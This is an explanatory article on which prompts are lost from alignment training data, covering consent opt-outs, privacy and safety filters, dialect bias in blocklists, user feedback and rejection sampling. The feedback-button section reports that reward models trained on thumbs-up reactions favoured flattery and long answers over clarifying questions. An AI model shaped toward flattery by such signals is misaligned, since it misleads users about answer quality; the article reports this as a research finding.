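# Which Prompts Drop Out of Alignment Training, and What Coverage Gaps Follow

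## What it means for a prompt to drop out of training

In alignment training, developers teach a language model to follow instructions and to take care when a request could lead to harm. This training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, much of it from the internet. Alignment training starts from prompts, the questions and instructions that a user might send.

Many of the prompts a developer gathers are never used to train the model. Some users opt out of having their conversations used. Filters remove dangerous requests and some harmless ones that resemble them. The model may produce dozens of answers to a hard mathematics problem without one passing the check for inclusion in the training data. Some pipelines discard prompts when annotators disagree about which answer is better. If all prompts were equally likely to be lost, the developer would have less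 data but the same mix. The concern is that sensitive, hard and contested prompts are lost more often than requests for recipes and travel tips, and that the finished model handles them worse as a result.

The *prompt pool* is all the prompts a pipeline starts from, before any removal. The *drop set* is the part of the pool that ends up with no training example, and the *retention rate* is the share that remains, either overall or within one kind of prompt. The *target population* is all the prompts on which the trained model should behave well, most of which nobody has typed yet. A *coverage gap* is a kind of prompt that is in the target population but is missing or under-represented in the training data. A coverage gap is also a *blind spot* if the trained model behaves measurably worse on that kind of prompt.

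Survey statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades. *SurveyMan* (2014), which describes a programming system for questionnaires, defines coverage error as the case where the respondents do not include the population of interest. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who respond differ from those who decline or cannot take part, which makes estimates based only on the respondents wrong. A prompt pool has a coverage error if it contains no Swahili prompts before filtering, and a nonresponse problem if it contains many but most fail a filter built for English. The finished datasets may look identical, so the original pool is needed to tell which problem occurred.

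### The forms of alignment data

The simplest form is the demonstration, a prompt paired with an answer worth imitating. The model trains to predict the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers mask the prompt in this step, leaving its tokens out of the training objective, so the model learns from the answers. A prompt without an answer therefore contributes nothing to this step.

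A preference comparison holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Developers often use comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

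Training adjusts the scores so that the answers annotators chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Since only the difference between scores matters, two poor answers can still make a usable comparison, as long as the annotator judges one better than the other. Some annotation forms allow a tie, while others have an even number of steps so that the annotator must favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce the annotator's rating to a binary signal for training, which cannot represent a tie.

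In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a prompt without an answer. The model writes answers during training, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to find a good answer to a difficult prompt in advance, but the developer still needs a way to score the model's answers. For arithmetic, a program can compare them with a known solution. For a question about abortion law, the developer will probably rely on a reward model, which may have been trained on few comparisons of answers on that subject.

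Lambert gives a sense of scale with counts for two well-documented recipes, the one OpenAI used for its 2022 model InstructGPT and Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024.

| Form of data | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 10,000 examples | about 1 million examples |
| Preference comparisons | 33,000 prompts | about 1 million pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts | about 10,000 prompts |

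The table's cells count different units, and a million pairs could come from far fewer than a million prompts. The InstructGPT paper also does not document whether its reinforcement learning prompts had already been used in other stages. So a prompt can drop out of one stage and still reach the model through another, and a retention rate means little unless the stage is specified. Outsiders cannot draw up this table for the leading commercial models because the developers have not released full training details.

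### Losing an answer and losing the prompt

Most pipelines throw away far more answers than prompts. In rejection sampling, a widely used technique, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and trains on the best. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build a set of roughly 800,000 examples for its reasoning model R1. Lambert works through a small case with five prompts and four answers each, where the reward model gives these scores:

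| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, all five prompts survive. If the developer instead keeps the five highest-scoring answers in the whole table, two come from prompt 3 (0.9 and 0.7), one each from prompts 1, 2 and 4, and none from prompt 5, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Both rules discard fifteen of the twenty answers, but the second keeps only 80% of the prompts, so we cannot tell from the rejection rate for answers how many prompts a pipeline lost.

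Keeping the best answer per prompt also has a drawback, because the model trains on a 0.6 answer to prompt 5 while a 0.7 answer to prompt 3 is discarded. Whether this is worse than ranking across prompts depends on why prompt 5 scored low. The model may have answered it badly, or the reward model may give low scores to everything on that subject. In the second case, ranking across prompts removes the subject for no good reason.

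Survey statisticians use the term *unit nonresponse* when a household never returns the questionnaire, which is comparable to a prompt landing in the drop set. They use *item nonresponse* when the household returns it with some questions blank, which is comparable to a prompt losing only some of its answers or ratings.

Item nonresponse is easy to overlook because the prompt stays in the dataset, but it can change what the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the ratings of highly inconsistent annotators from data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Counting the surviving prompts would not reveal these changes. The new verdicts may well be better, since Ghafouri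 and colleagues think many of the inconsistent ratings reflect no real preference. But they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so removing those ratings could not be neutral.

### Coverage of prompts and coverage of answers

A dataset can also contain many prompts of one kind but only a narrow range of answers to them. For example, it might include a thousand questions about assisted dying, each with a polite refusal as its only surviving answer. That dataset would cover the prompts but include none of the answers that a thoughtful doctor or a grieving relative might want.

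*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) varied these two kinds of diversity separately. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. To vary the answers, the researchers trained off-policy on ready-made answers, keeping 1, 4, 16 or all 64 distinct ones and repeating them to fill each batch of 64. To vary the prompts, they trained on-policy with more or fewer semantically distinct queries. They measured accuracy and "state coverage", where a state is roughly the text the model has to continue. One query reached 71.5% of the states used as the benchmark. Sixteen reached 98.9%, with accuracy matching that of training on the full data.

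This suggests that a pipeline can lose a great many near-duplicates with little harm, and that the overall retention rate is a poor proxy for coverage. The result is less reassuring about selective losses, because the researchers picked their sixteen queries to be unlike one another, whereas a filter that removes an entire subject makes the remaining prompts less varied. Their 100% mark also came from a held-out portion of the same full data, so the comparison could not reveal kinds of prompts that the full data lacked.

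### Missing completely at random, at random, and not at random

How much missing data harms an estimate depends on why the data are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the data to go missing, and statisticians still classify missing data using categories that grew out of that paper. Here, $x$ is what the developer recorded about a prompt, $y$ is the value that may be missing (say, the label annotators would give), and $R = 1$ if the prompt survives.

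Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the chance of loss is unrelated to anything about the prompt or its answer:

$$P(R=1 \mid x, y) = P(R=1)$$

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The equivalent in alignment would be shuffling the prompts across files and then losing one file in twenty to a disk failure.

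Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance of loss depends only on recorded features:

$$P(R=1 \mid x, y) = P(R=1 \mid x)$$

In van Buuren's example, a scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but the analyst knows which surface it was on. Similarly, suppose a developer can pay annotators for every English prompt but only a random half of the Polish ones. Polish prompts go missing far more often, but the developer has recorded each prompt's language, and chance alone determines which Polish prompts are missing. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", even though the pattern isn't random in the everyday sense.

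Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance that $y$ is missing still depends on $y$ after accounting for $x$. For example, a scale might fail more often on heavy objects. In alignment, annotators might skip a comparison whenever they find both answers offensive, and the system might not record why. The missing labels would then be mostly unfavorable, and the remaining labels would make the model's answers look better than the annotators thought they were.

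The textbook credits all three categories to Rubin. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention MCAR. Rubin wrote of data being "observed at random", which together with MAR amounts to one version of what statisticians now call MCAR. He showed that likelihood and Bayesian analyses can ignore the process that made data go missing if the data are MAR and the parameters of that process are distinct from the ones under study. For inferences based on repeated sampling, he also required the data to be observed at random.

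"Ignore" there means only that an analyst who models how labels depend on language can leave the coin toss out of the model. But a developer who just trains on the surviving data still has too little Polish. Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners may read "ignorability" as permission to forget that data are missing.

They also found that statisticians use MAR in two senses. *Realised* MAR concerns only the pattern of losses that actually occurred, while *everywhere* MAR covers every pattern that could have occurred. The everywhere sense is more useful for a pipeline that will run again on new prompts. The formulas above also assume that each prompt is independent of the rest, which can be false. In Lambert's table, for example, prompt 5 dropped out under the overall ranking partly because other prompts scored well. Seaman and colleagues' more general definition allows for this by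 considering the values and losses of the whole dataset together.

Whether missing labels count as MAR or MNAR can depend on what the developer records. Suppose tired annotators skip more comparisons and also judge more harshly. If the developer logs how long each annotator has been working, and that captures the tiredness, the loss can count as MAR. Without the log, no recorded feature explains how the skipped labels differ from the kept ones, and the same loss is MNAR. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that the datasets open to analysis typically contain prompts, candidate answers and a label, but often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached annotators. Outside researchers are therefore often less able than the developer to account for missing labels, even with every published record.

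Researchers have only begun to apply this vocabulary to alignment. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note that only a subset of prompts or outputs receive labels and that responses or annotations may be missing not at random. They suggest modelling missing data explicitly in future work.

### The prompt's text usually survives

When a prompt drops out of training, the developer usually still has its entire text but lacks an acceptable answer, or a label that ranks two answers. The main exception is when a user opts out, because the developer may never hold that conversation. By contrast, when a household never answers the door, a survey team has only an address and perhaps a few facts about the neighbourhood.

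*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of this situation. It assumes that the inputs and two AI-generated outputs are always available, and that a limited budget buys human judgements for some of them. Each judgement is either a cheap preference between the two outputs or, at a higher price, the preference and the true label. The researchers set the probability of buying a judgement based only on the input and the two outputs, so the data are missing at random (MAR) by design.

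A filter that reads only the text of a prompt has the same property, even if no one designed it to. Two prompts with identical text have the same chance of removal, whatever labels they would have received. In principle, then, the loss is MAR, which most standard corrections assume.

Even when MAR holds, some kinds of prompt may have no chance of survival. If a rule removes every prompt that names a nerve agent, the loss depends only on recorded text, so MAR holds, but no such prompts remain to learn from. Methods that rely on MAR reweight the surviving prompts of each kind to represent the lost ones, which is impossible when none survive. These methods therefore also require every kind of prompt to have some chance of survival, a separate condition that text filters can easily violate.

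Whether prompts are missing at random also depends on how finely they are described. Hardly any two prompts have the same text, so developers compare kinds of prompt, using tags such as "medical" or "politics". The chance that a prompt is dropped may depend only on its full text, yet still vary among prompts with the same tag. For example, if a filter removes medical prompts that mention overdoses, the remaining medical prompts are milder, and annotators would have labelled the removed ones differently. For an analyst who can see only the tag, the data are then missing not at random (MNAR).

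If a question has one correct answer, its full text already fixes that answer. Once an analyst accounts for the text, whether the prompt drops out cannot also depend on the answer, so MAR holds trivially. This is not useful, because nobody has a second copy of the prompt to learn from. But annotators can give opposite labels to the same contested prompt, so whether it drops out can depend on the label even after the analyst accounts for the full text.

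### A pool of 10,000 prompts

To see how these losses add up, suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 8,000 ordinary ones and 2,000 contested ones, where reasonable people disagree about the best answer. Suppose also that the pipeline retains 95% of the ordinary prompts and 50% of the contested ones.

| | In the pool | Retention rate | Survive | Drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 95% | 7,600 | 400 |
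| Contested | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 86% | 8,600 | 1,400 |

Although the pipeline kept 86% of prompts overall, contested prompts fell from 20% of the pool to 11.6% of the training data (1,000 of 8,600). They make up 71% of the dropped prompts. If the pipeline had dropped the same number of prompts at random, about 1,720 contested prompts would have remained and their share would still be 20%.

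In general, if contested prompts make up a share $s$ of the pool, and the retention rates are $r_c$ for contested and $r_o$ for ordinary prompts, their share of the training data is

$$s' = \frac{s\,r_c}{s\,r_c + (1-s)\,r_o}$$

Only the ratio of the two retention rates affects this share, so a pipeline can discard more prompts without distorting the mix further. If both rates were halved, to 25% and 47.5%, the pipeline would keep only 4,300 prompts, but contested ones would still make up 11.6% of them.

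The table doesn't show which contested prompts survived. If the developer tagged them beforehand and then removed half at random, the loss is missing at random (MAR), and the 1,000 that remain resemble the 1,000 that were removed. If the pipeline removed the half on which annotators disagreed most and kept no record of the disagreement, the remaining prompts are the less disputed ones. Repeating them in training until they make up 20% again would not bring back the most disputed prompts.

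A whole topic could also be missing even though 50% of the contested prompts survive. Suppose 300 of the contested prompts concern assisted dying and all of them drop out. The 1,000 survivors then come from the other 1,700, a retention rate of 59%, and every figure in the table stays the same. The developer would find the gap only by splitting the contested prompts further, by topic.

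## Sensitive prompts removed before any answer is written

A man who injects drugs has just tested positive for HIV and asks a chatbot how to tell his partner. He gives his partner's name, mentions his clinic and uses blunt words about sex. A chatbot should handle this question well, but his account settings, a check for personal data, a safety filter, a language filter or a search for near-duplicates could remove the prompt from training before the developer samples any answers. Most of these steps seem more likely to remove his question than a request for a pancake recipe. Researchers have measured the difference for only a few of them, mostly on web pages rather than chats.

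### Accounts and consent settings

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analyzed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Most of the analysis reflects policies from May 2025, but it also covers Anthropic's announcement that August of a switch from opt-in to opt-out. The evidence on Amazon is thin because it comes from a notice in the chat interface, and Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats. The paper is also inconsistent about Google, which has an opt-out according to the table but no clear way to opt out according to the text.

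By contrast, developers typically exclude business customers' chats from training unless the organization chooses to share them. If the man typed his question into a chatbot his employer pays for, the question would probably never reach the prompt pool. The same goes for what lawyers, nurses and engineers ask on such accounts, which presumably includes much specialized work.

Some companies also restrict training on teenagers' chats. Anthropic does not accept users under 18, though it does not verify their age. Microsoft accepts teenagers but says it does not train its Copilot chatbot on their data, and Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not state their approach, and King and colleagues infer that they probably train on teenagers' chats by default. If a company serves teenagers but leaves out their chats, its training data may contain few questions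 about sex or self-harm in the words a fifteen-year-old would use.

These defaults seem to have lasted into 2026, going by secondary accounts. According to a guide from the privacy company DeleteMe, OpenAI trains on chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out, and does not train on chats from business, education or API accounts. DuckDuckGo says in its *Survey* (2026) that most chat services train on conversations unless users opt out, though the company sells itself on privacy and has an interest in making this claim. The trade outlet PPC Land describes recent policy changes at Meta and OpenAI, but these concern advertising and personalization.

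Few people seem to use the opt-out. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 15 of them (7.1%) had opted out of training, and 28.9% had known that they could. Fifteen people are too few to show reliably what kind of user opts out. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 US users and found that frequent users were more likely to manage their privacy settings, while demographics made little difference. They asked about settings in general, so the pattern may not hold for training opt-outs. If it does, opt-outs remove a larger share of prompts than of users. If 7% of users opt out and each writes three times as many prompts as everyone else, about 18% of all prompts would be lost.

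Whether those prompts are unusually sensitive matters more, but no published study seems to have compared them with the rest. Outsiders cannot see them, and the users have asked the developer not to train on them. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive. If that feeling led directly to opting out, presumably far more than 7% of people would opt out.

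Some users remove sensitive information from their prompts to protect themselves. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 27% had done so, almost four times as many as had opted out. One student in a small interview study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), let the developer train on their chats because they had already taken out the important details. Such prompts stay in the pool, but they are vaguer than the questions the users had.

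An account-wide opt-out removes all of a user's prompts, including requests for pancake recipes as well as medical questions. Temporary chats are probably more selective, because people open one with a particular conversation in mind. OpenAI leaves these chats out of training by default, according to TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models*. The man in the example might well have used one. His prompt would then be missing not at random (MNAR), because it would be missing due to its content and the developer would have no usable record of that content.

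Public chat logs do not solve this problem. WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, comes from people who agreed to share their transcripts in exchange for free access. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains that the non-toxic release also excludes conversations flagged as toxic and masks the personal details that its creators detected. Anyone who used it to measure what filters remove would be starting with prompts that had already passed through several filters.

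### Personal data

If the man's prompt reaches the developer's training pipeline, it still contains a name, a clinic and a diagnosis. The developer could mask the name and keep the rest, or discard the whole prompt. Of the six companies that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft said it removes specific kinds of personal data from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and "sensitive personal data". OpenAI and Anthropic were less specific, saying they may de-identify data.

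Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of one pipeline, which the company used to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Rules and models check the chats for high-risk identifiers before anyone annotates them. The description of these checks does not include removal rates, so readers cannot tell which subjects lose the most.

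Masking a name removes little from a prompt, but sensitive data can be the subject of the question. California's privacy law counts information about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religious belief, ethnic origin and union membership as sensitive. If a developer stripped all of that from the man's prompt, only a question about how to tell a partner something would remain. King and colleagues also point out that removing identifiers does not fully protect people, because the context can still identify them. Knowing how someone contracted HIV reveals more than the diagnosis alone. A cautious developer therefore has some reason to drop the whole prompt, and that reason is stronger the more context the user gave.

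### What safety filters flag

Meta's pipeline also runs safety classifiers when it samples chats for training. Outsiders cannot check what those classifiers remove, but they can test similar published filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean web text for pretraining. They also tested three guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe.

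Two of the filters are word lists, HateBase for slurs and Shutterstock for sexual vocabulary. The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are trained classifiers. The guard models are Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark. The researchers ran all seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared how often each flagged sentences that mention different groups. The four systems below showed the clearest differences by gender.

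| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The slur list showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, because it contains no trans-related vocabulary. The largest gap was between regions. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe. Dolma flagged only 8.1% of the same Central American sentences, and HateBERT flagged 0.4%. Rates that are near 100% in some systems and very low in others might come from a cluster of similar pages, such as sex adverts, rather than from how the systems treat Central Americans in general.

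These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they do not mean that the Shutterstock list removes three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard model classified only about 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe. Starting from flagged sentences could also distort the comparison between groups. If most transgender mentions entered the sample because of the sexual word list, while more mentions of other groups entered because of Dolma or HateBERT, Shutterstock would have a higher rate for transgender mentions almost by construction, and so would any guard model that tends to agree with it. A cleaner test would take every sentence that mentions each group and count how many get flagged.

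Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guard models flagged. They wanted to keep 76 sentences as practical information and 54 as political viewpoints. One of the practical sentences, which Dolma had flagged, was about how to examine warts.

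These figures are not general error rates, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students also cannot represent the public, and their verdicts matched only 85% of the time. But the result suggests that, at least in borderline cases, a flag is weak evidence that a person would want the text removed.

The choice of guard model also affects which text is removed. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between guard models with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, but Llama-Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The models also flag different subjects. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, 69% of those Llama-Guard labeled unsafe concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 23% of those Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe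 concerned politically sensitive topics. A developer who filtered chats with Qwen3Guard would probably lose more political prompts, many of them contested.

### Dialect and the C4 blocklist

The Shutterstock list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The creators of C4, a large collection of web text for pretraining, later used it as a blocklist and dropped every page that contained any word on it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the blocklist cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. It removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

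Only 31% of a sample of pages removed by the blocklist belonged to mainly sexual clusters. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of any other identity. The researchers read a small sample of removed pages containing the words "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The rest were the kind of page the blocklist was meant to catch.

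*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to newer filters. It compared African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, with White Mainstream English. The researchers scored web texts in both varieties with 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. The researchers compared average scores rather than removals at a fixed cutoff, so the study doesn't show how much more AAL text the filters would remove.

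Both studies estimate a document's dialect with the same classifier, which was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL to check texts from C4 that the classifier had labeled as AAL. Among the texts it labeled most confidently, with a probability of at least 0.9, the speakers found features of AAL in only 23%. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter should score low. The comparison of 16 filters used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so junk pages may account for part of the gap.

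### From web pages to chat prompts

All three studies concern web text, and some of their findings apply to chats better than others. A word list ignores context in chats too. The C4 blocklist includes the word "sex", so it would flag the man's question as well as a pornographic page. But a two-line prompt is much less likely than a long web page to contain a listed word, so a blocklist would probably remove a smaller share of short prompts. Long conversations are more like web pages in this respect, especially if the developer discards the whole exchange over one flagged message.

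The results for guard models are more relevant, because developers build these models to judge chats, and Stranisci and colleagues entered each sentence as though a user had typed it. But an isolated sentence from an escort advert is not much like a question from someone who wants help. The man's prompt makes its purpose fairly clear, so a guard model might pass it. We can therefore learn little about chats from the size of the gaps in the audit. The direction of the gaps seems more likely to hold, particularly for subjects that share vocabulary with sex or abuse, but nobody appears to have tested this on the chats that a developer filtered out.

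Language filters raise a similar problem. C4's creators kept a page only if a detector gave it at least a 99% chance of being English. That threshold could remove the man's prompt if he mixed English with Spanish, as many bilingual people do. Deas and colleagues found that language filters were among those that scored AAL lower, and Dodge and colleagues warn that language detectors work much better for English than for other languages. Neither group tested mixed-language prompts. A company with users around the world has less reason to be this strict. Meta tracks language and region when it samples chats so that its data cover different groups of users.

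Deduplication may help sensitive prompts. Meta's pipeline represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and prunes prompts whose embeddings are close together. Common requests have the most near-duplicates, so pruning removes more of them and rarer requests make up a larger share of what is left. Losing near-duplicates is probably harmless in most cases, given how well sixteen varied queries did in the distillation experiment. The risk is that two prompts can look alike but need different answers, such as a question about starting HIV medication and one about stopping it, which might differ by a single word.

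At the end of its selection process, Meta adjusts the sample to match either the original mix of traffic or preset targets. This can restore a filtered subject's share using the prompts that survived, but the gap remains if the targets reflect traffic after filtering rather than before. One of the other criteria at this stage favors prompts that the model understands and answers well, which could count against unusual questions, though another is meant to keep enough difficult prompts in the sample.

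### Who presses the feedback buttons

A prompt that is not removed may still lack a rating. Most chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train on those reactions. Meta's team tried models that predict several such signals, including whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found that the reactions were biased in several ways.

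Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and reacted only to the final answer. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night, which rewarded flattery. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the type of chat without judging the answer. Meta ended up using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, not in reinforcement learning.

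These findings show when people react and in what kinds of chat, but they give much less information about which people react. Chatting with an AI character on Instagram is also very different from asking for medical advice. Still, the bias against clarifying questions is a concern for sensitive prompts. A good reply to the man might start by asking whether he and his partner have had sex in the past few days, because emergency treatment to prevent infection has to start quickly. If he behaves like Meta's users, he is unlikely to give that reply a thumbs-up. If satisfied and disappointed users react at different rates, the missing ratings are MNAR, which makes them hard to correct for statistically.

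### The case for removal

There are still good reasons to remove many of these prompts. Language models can memorize parts of their training data, and Malki and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted people's names and addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Deleting a chat from the company's servers does not remove what a model has already learned from it, although almost half of the users surveyed expected it to do so immediately or within a few days. Retraining the model after every deletion request would be far too expensive, and methods for making large models forget specific data are not yet reliable. European law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent. A developer can honor that right much more easily if it never trained on the chat.

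Chats can also reach human readers. King and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI both describe using people to review chats for training. They also cite an investigation in which contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received. The man with HIV probably does not want a stranger to read his question alongside his partner's name. Removal can also protect the reviewers. A prompt that describes child abuse in detail could be useful for training, but someone may have to read it and compare several answers to it.

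Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist used to filter the C4 dataset also removed many texts that native speakers of African American Language (AAL) considered inappropriate for a model to generate, or that reinforced stereotypes about them. They warn that collecting more AAL text without its speakers' consent and involvement could expose them to new privacy risks.

These are strong reasons for a developer not to train on this man's message, but much weaker reasons to leave a model without any examples of how to talk about an HIV diagnosis. The developer could delete his message and ask a clinician to write a fictional one on the same subject.

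## Hard prompts lost when no sampled answer passes the check

A prompt that gets through the filters still needs an answer, and developers often have a model write it. The form of rejection sampling in Lambert's example ranks the answers, so the developer can always keep the best one for each prompt. For mathematics and code, developers usually apply a pass-or-fail check instead. The pipeline takes each prompt through four steps:

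1. A model writes $k$ answers.
2. A checker tests each answer, for example by comparing its final number with a reference answer or by running a program on test cases.
3. The answers that pass go into the training data.
4. If none passes, the prompt drops out.

### The chance of losing a prompt

The *acceptance rate* $a$ is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt passes the check. Each answer fails with probability $1-a$, so if the model samples its answers independently, the chance that all $k$ fail is

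$$P(\text{lost}) = (1-a)^k$$

With four answers, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.5 drops out 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05 drops out 81% of the time. More answers help, but very hard prompts need a lot of them:

| Acceptance rate | Lost with 4 answers | Lost with 16 answers | Lost with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 3% | under 0.01% |
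| 0.05 | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 85% | 53% |

The developer could instead keep sampling until an answer passes. The expected number of tries $E$ satisfies $E = 1 + (1-a)E$, because the first try always happens, and with probability $1-a$ it fails and the process starts again. So $E = 1/a$, which is 2 tries at an acceptance rate of 0.5 and 20 at 0.05. Capping the number of tries at this average would still lose many prompts. With a cap of 20, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.05 drops out 36% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes 59 tries.

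Hard prompts that survive also contribute fewer accepted answers. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05, and the model answers each one four times. The harder prompts would make up about 17% of the surviving prompts but only 9% of the accepted answers.

Two pools with the same average acceptance rate can lose different shares of their prompts. If every prompt has an acceptance rate of 0.5, a pipeline that samples four answers per prompt loses about 6% of the pool. If answers always pass for half the prompts and never pass for the other half, the average is still 0.5, but the pipeline loses 50%.

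### DART-Math and sampling by difficulty

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured these losses in MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset widely used to train models in mathematics. It examined the part of the dataset in which a model had written new answers to the training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems graded by difficulty from Level 1 to Level 5. Although Level 5, the hardest, is the largest group in MATH, 51.1% of its questions had no new answer in MetaMathQA, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the samples.

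Those questions did not vanish completely, because MATH includes a human-written solution to each one. Tong and colleagues argue that these solutions are less detailed than synthetic answers and less useful for training.

This happened because the pipeline gave every question the same number of tries. Tong and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran plain rejection sampling themselves with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open model trained for mathematics. The run produced at least one new answer for 84.9% of the MATH training questions overall, but for only 62.9% of those at Level 5. The table uses the same measure.

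| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 48.9% |
| Plain rejection sampling | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 62.9% |
| DART-Math | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The model could answer most of the missing questions if it had enough tries. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL answered 90% of a sample of MATH test questions correctly at least once when given a little over 100 tries at each. So Tong and colleagues built two datasets by giving harder questions more tries.

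In the first method, *Uniform*, the model keeps answering each question until it has 40 correct answers. In the second, *Prop2Diff*, the target rises in proportion to the question's difficulty, up to 192 correct answers, with at least one for every question. Tong and colleagues define difficulty as the share of the model's own answers that are wrong. Under *Prop2Diff*, Level 5 questions averaged 107 answers each, compared with 14 for Level 1. Both methods cap the number of tries, since the model would otherwise keep trying some questions forever.

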